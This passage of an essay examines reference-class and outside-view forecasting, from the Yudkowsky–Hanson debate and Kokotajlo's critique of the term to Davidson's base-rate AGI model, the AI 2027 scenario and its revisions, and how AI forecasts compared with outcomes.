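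Muehlhauser had a researcher check whether anyone had foreseen this. The semiconductor industry's planning reports had warned of a possible wall between 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the industry would hit it. Editions from 2001 to 2005 still gave speeds that were far too optimistic, though the reports called them targets. So the industry's causal analysis correctly identified the danger, but even the industry didn't fully act on it. The analysis also concerned chips, which engineers understood far better than anyone understood future AI.

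### One barrel, and reference class tennis

By 2010 a blogger called taw had applied the outside view much more bluntly, arguing that belief in a coming "singularity" belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and that those beliefs have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky replied to both taw and Hanson in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*.

The post sets aside the labels and considers what the evidence supports. Suppose records show that many students planned to finish homework eight to ten days early but finished only a day or two early. A new student with the same history now promises to finish eight days early. Yudkowsky compares the forecast to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. The past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, so it makes sense to predict one day early and disregard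 the student's reasons.

Hanson's evidence is a short list of doubling times for brains, hunters, farmers and industry. Yudkowsky found the extrapolation interesting but thought the cases were too far apart to be persuasive. He objected more strongly to the advice to accept it and distrust any further argument about how AI works. The evidence for that advice came from tasks like homework and Christmas shopping, and it doesn't show that people should rely on four growth rates instead of reasoning about self-improving machines.

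Yudkowsky called the dispute *reference class tennis*, in which each side picks the class that favours its conclusion. Taw picks failed prophecies and expects nothing to happen, while Hanson picks the rise of farming and industry and expects the whole economy to accelerate. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution, and conclude that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative." People will be able to match the outcome to a class afterwards, whatever it is.

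The choice of comparison decides the point on which Yudkowsky and Hanson differed. Hanson had noted in 2008 that our form of life seems to have wiped out all others, whereas the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, mainly because knowledge leaked. Forecasters will therefore worry about a single winner if they start with the origin of life, but not if they start with industry. Philosophers call the general difficulty of choosing a comparison the reference class problem, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) discusses it even for insurance and medicine, where data are plentiful.

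Taw's argument is the weakest of the three. Even if every past prediction in a class has failed, that doesn't justify a forecast of 0% for the next one. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a chance from s successes in n trials, is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which gives about 1% after a hundred failures and no successes. Taw's class also mixes religious prophecies with predictions based on technology, though these may fail for different reasons. And it consists of beliefs, whereas Hanson's consists of events, and the world has changed enormously at least twice, whether or not anyone predicted it.

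### Which abstractions have a record

Hanson thought the post was unfair. He pointed out in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never claimed that one projection ended the discussion. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually make that claim, but said he had in a 2008 post. There, Hanson warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception, and suggested that people favour inside views to show off their knowledge. Yudkowsky's complaint about that passage is fair, since it gives readers a reason to discount an objection before they hear it.

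Hanson's more important reply was that inside and outside views form a continuum. Every forecast ignores some details and groups cases under some general concept. Outside views use surface-level concepts that are widely known to be useful, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. The question is then how well grounded the concepts are. Hanson asked Yudkowsky to explain what "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why that omission is reasonable here, and how well others have predicted with those terms. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says that people should show that new theories work on familiar subjects first, because the distant future is "just the wrong place to try new things."

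This is a better standard than asking which argument counts as the outside view, and Yudkowsky would have to do a lot to meet it. But Hanson's own forecast doesn't clearly meet it either. Economists have long used exponential growth to describe particular periods. Extending this to a law about successive eras was new, and Hanson wrote in his 1998 paper that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled history that way. The series fitted the past but hadn't yet predicted a transition. Hanson was also less sure of the pattern than Yudkowsky's criticism might suggest. When asked in 2008 how surprised he would be if it broke, he put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

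Choosing a familiar concept doesn't end the disagreement either, because people can draw opposite forecasts from the same past events. In the same comments, Hanson called earlier contacts the obvious outside view for a future meeting with aliens. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate the trend of those contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict very peaceful aliens.

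### Combining outside views, or dropping the phrase

Muehlhauser recommended that forecasters consult several reference classes instead of looking for the one correct class, weight them by relevance, and adjust the result for anything important they miss. A visitor choosing a restaurant, for example, might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. If the visitor has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, they should change the forecast, because none of those sources reflects that. Muehlhauser also recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view," as a reminder that somebody chose it.

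The adjustment restores the case-specific evidence that Yudkowsky's 2007 rule left out. Using several classes also answers Yudkowsky's complaint that Hanson's method gave a more precise answer than anyone's knowledge justified. But a diner learns whose recommendations to trust by eating many meals, and nobody can learn the right weights for AI that way. The classes in the 2010 dispute also concern different questions. Taw's is about whether a new world will come at all, Hanson's is about how fast the economy will grow, and Yudkowsky's is about how sharp the break will be, so averaging the three makes no sense. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) still treats how to decide beforehand which class to use as an open question.

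Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a more drastic remedy in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). Someone had told him that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in the abilities of human-level AI) must use the outside view, because nobody had ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought the opposite was true, since the outside view works best when there are many past cases.

Daniel Kokotajlo had once urged people to use the outside view far more. He then heard people apply the name to extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried most that people would trust the other methods because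 they shared a name with reference-class forecasting, which had a good reputation. For example, someone who adds a few years to a forecast to offset other people's enthusiasm is correcting a bias by intuition, whereas the original research corrected it with records of past cases.

Kokotajlo wanted people to permanently stop using the phrases "outside view" and "inside view" and instead name what they were doing, whether that was using a reference class, an analogy, a trend or a guess. He did not object to the methods themselves. In his terms, Hanson's four growth modes would be an analogy or an extended trend, because Kokotajlo reserves "reference class" for larger samples and closer matches.

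A later reviewer on LessWrong liked the examples but thought the ban on the term "outside view" had done harm. The reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy," and nobody gives up those words. Rationalists usually "taboo" a word only for the length of a discussion, to find out what they mean by it. The reviewer remembered "taboo the outside view" as a slogan that had tended to make conversations worse, and preferred asking people which method they meant. Kokotajlo called that milder version very sensible but stood by the original because others had told him that the slogan helped. Both were relying on memory and anecdote, and Kokotajlo suggested a poll to find out whether the slogan had helped.

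The milder version has the advantage of keeping a distinction people still find useful. Another reader agreed with Kokotajlo that calling Hanson's growth modes an "outside view" had made the argument sound stronger than it was. But this reader kept using the terms for two styles of reasoning, looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms, without assuming that either had scientific backing.

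## How rationalists and AI forecasters use base rates, and how their forecasts fared

While Hanson, Yudkowsky and later Kokotajlo argued about when base rates apply, other people used them to plan their own work, compete in forecasting tournaments and eventually forecast AI. Outside the rationalist community, most of these people got the idea from Kahneman or the psychologist Philip Tetlock rather than from Yudkowsky's post.

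### The post in rationalist practice

The post belongs to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. About a hundred later posts and comments link to *Planning Fallacy*. Ten of them are threads welcoming newcomers to LessWrong, and a Sequences reading group was still linking to it in January 2026. The most popular post linking to it is a 2011 guide to beating procrastination. Yudkowsky also named a chapter of his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* after the planning fallacy, which probably introduced the idea to more readers than the blog did. This evidence shows that people read and cited the post, but not that they planned better afterwards.

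LessWrong's reference page, also called *Planning Fallacy*, gives a milder version of the advice. It recommends basing an estimate on finished projects "of similar type and scale" instead of adding up subtasks, but leaves out the instruction to ignore what is special about the current project.

One of the first commenters on the post described a better method from software development. Programmers estimate each task in "ideal days," on which nothing goes wrong, then check how many ideal days of work they finished last month. A team that finished 8 ideal days of work in 20 working days would multiply its next estimate by 2.5, so a job of 10 ideal days becomes 25 working days. The method keeps the programmers' sense of which jobs are bigger and uses their record only to scale the estimates. That makes sense if people's estimates are too low but still informative, as those of Buehler's thesis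 students were.

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that began running workshops in 2012, taught a different technique called Murphyjitsu. Participants imagine that their plan has already failed and notice how surprised they are. If they aren't very surprised, they work out what most likely went wrong, change the plan to prevent it, and repeat until failure would shock them. Murphyjitsu relies entirely on the inside view. The students who wrote worst-case scenarios ignored them when predicting a date, but Murphyjitsu is meant to improve the plan, and those experiments didn't test whether imagining failure does that.

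### Training forecasters to use comparison classes

Tetlock's advice has better evidence behind it. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, and the researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour.

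Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. In the simplest form of the score, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Unlike a count of projects finished on time, the Brier score penalizes both overestimates and underestimates.

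The module taught forecasters to look for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. It also taught them to update their forecasts, use statistical models and review their past mistakes, among other things. No group learned about comparison classes alone, so the study couldn't measure how much of the improvement came from them. Chang and colleagues left that question to future research. Most of the tournament questions were resolved within months and concerned events with many precedents, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting AGI, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task.

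Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner brought the approach to a wide audience in *Superforecasting* (2015), which recommends starting from a base rate and adjusting it for the case at hand. This method is much closer to Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure than to Yudkowsky's rule.

### A base-rate forecast of AGI

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, produced the most careful attempt to do what Yudkowsky had called impossible in 2005. The report is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), and Hanson was among its reviewers. Davidson takes the term "outside view" from Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then asks what that person should believe about AI timelines.

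Davidson bases p, the chance of success in the first year, on four reference classes. He rejects the unmodified Laplace's rule because it starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. If each year counts as a failed trial, that rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year after 64 failures, and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

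| Reference class | What it suggests for p | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
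| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, then lowers his probability estimate because the list leaves out failures. He uses the third to check that the same method, applied to other technologies, wouldn't predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. He settles on a range for p of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central figure, and says that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

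Each year without success then lowers the chance for the next:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

Here n is the number of years that have passed without success. Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller started with a 1/2 chance of rain on any day, the chance for tomorrow falls to 1/12. If the traveller started with 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because ten dry days are unsurprising in a place where it seldom rains.

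For AGI, a p of 1/300 and 64 failed years give a chance of 1/364 for 2021. The chance of no AGI in the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except 363/379, which is 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2%. With a p of 1/100 it would be 8.9%, and with 1/1000 it would be 1.5%.

Sixty-four years of failure to build AGI reduced the estimated yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364. This is a useful answer to people who dismiss AGI because researchers have been promising it for decades. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 must have started out expecting it to take centuries.

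Davidson also counts trials by AI researchers' work or by computing power instead of by time. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contain many more trials, and the central estimate rises to 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computing power. His weighted combination of all these versions gives 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

Davidson's model doesn't overcome the reference class problem. The lowest and highest values of p that he thinks defensible, 1/3000 and 1/50, give chances of AGI by 2036 of about 0.5% and 12%. But the model identifies exactly which judgment causes the difference, which reference class tennis usually doesn't.

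The more serious limitation is that the model doesn't account for how close AI researchers are to succeeding. With p at 1/300, it gives a 1/370 chance of AGI in 2027, and it would give the same chance if AI hadn't improved at all since 2021. Davidson acknowledges this and presents the result as a starting point to adjust with other evidence. In 2021 he expected such evidence to lower the near-term figures, because the best systems were so far from AGI. By late 2026 the evidence seems to support raising them.

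### AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had objected to the phrase "outside view," took almost the opposite approach to Davidson's. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story. The team wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and wrote it again. They drew on trends, wargames, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. In the story, AI takes over all coding work at the leading company in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. In a note added that November, the team explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

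A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is bound to be wrong in places, but the detail makes it easy to score. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for its first year with what happened.

| | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
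| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, progress on the measurable predictions had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's own team did the scoring, but they don't seem to have been generous to themselves. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but nearly half of those were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added that the pace was about 75% based on newer data.

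One result depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The horizon for 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the forecasting team's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

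The team's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will be so good at coding that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

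A much bigger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All the team's forecasters now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

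The forecast changed so much in three months that the team either was too confident in August or has overreacted since, and it isn't yet clear which. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate, which is rough. But the change also shows the advantage of the team's method over Davidson's, because the team could revise their forecast on evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and Davidson's formula has no input for it.

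### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Nobody can score forecasts of when AGI will arrive yet, but several groups have also forecast nearer milestones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). The participants exchanged arguments and made forecasts about AI and other subjects.

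The institute's 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, shows that superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On four AI questions, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

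The people best known for using base rates did worse, but the figures don't measure how much they relied on base rates for these forecasts. Four questions about a single burst of progress are also a small sample.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel has also underestimated the pace of AI progress so far. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 of METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, up from a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

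The same panel's dates for AGI are far later than Kokotajlo's. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% times 50%). The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

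Extending trends has also given forecasts that were too low. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra chose 24 in case progress was speeding up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March the best estimate had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, and the forecast seemed much too conservative. The new estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. But the Epoch AI report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

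The sharpest break from trend is in OpenAI's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old line for nine months would have expected a drop of less than 0.02, but the new line gives nearly 0.12.

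The old trend was a poor guide here, but it may not have been a normal trend. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining and then caught up all at once. If so, the sudden improvement was partly a delayed one, and someone who knew why progress had been so slow would have had a reason to distrust the trend. Yudkowsky accused trend forecasters of ignoring this kind of causal knowledge.

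The break also doesn't show that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend. Two broad indexes of AI ability show no matching break, and the speedup in Anthropic's loss is less clear.

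### Whether the planning fallacy applies to AI forecasts

The planning fallacy concerns people's own projects, and most of these forecasters aren't building AI, so it isn't a good reason to add a few years to an early date for AGI. In Buehler's tutorial experiment, the observers overestimated how long the students would take. The superforecasters of 2022, who were also judging other people's work, similarly expected AI progress to take longer than it did.

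The reasons for lateness may also differ. A builder is late if any one of many things goes wrong. But several companies are working on AI with different methods, and AI reaches a milestone as soon as one of them succeeds. A setback at one company therefore matters less than a strike on a building site, unless all the companies are stuck on the same problem.

The fallacy applies more directly to people at the AI companies. When *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues counted the confidence of some company researchers as modest evidence for short timelines. People at the companies know more than outsiders, but they are predicting when their own project will succeed, which is a good reason to discount their dates somewhat. It is unclear how much to discount them, since there is no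 record of earlier AGI projects that succeeded.

Some short timelines have slipped too. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year, and respondents to a separate survey expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with models perhaps completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the large jump needed to reach that level. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a group of forecasters. Only one of them moved their date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

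These misses don't fit the planning fallacy neatly either, because most of these forecasters were predicting other people's work. A detailed story may still have a similar effect on observers. In the tax-return study by Newby-Clark and colleagues, observers who read an optimistic scenario expected its writer to finish early. The story in *AI 2027* may have influenced its own forecasters in the same way, although their later dates moved in both directions as new measurements came in. The survey respondents who were too optimistic about SWE-bench also underestimated the AI companies' revenue, expecting only about half of what the companies earned.
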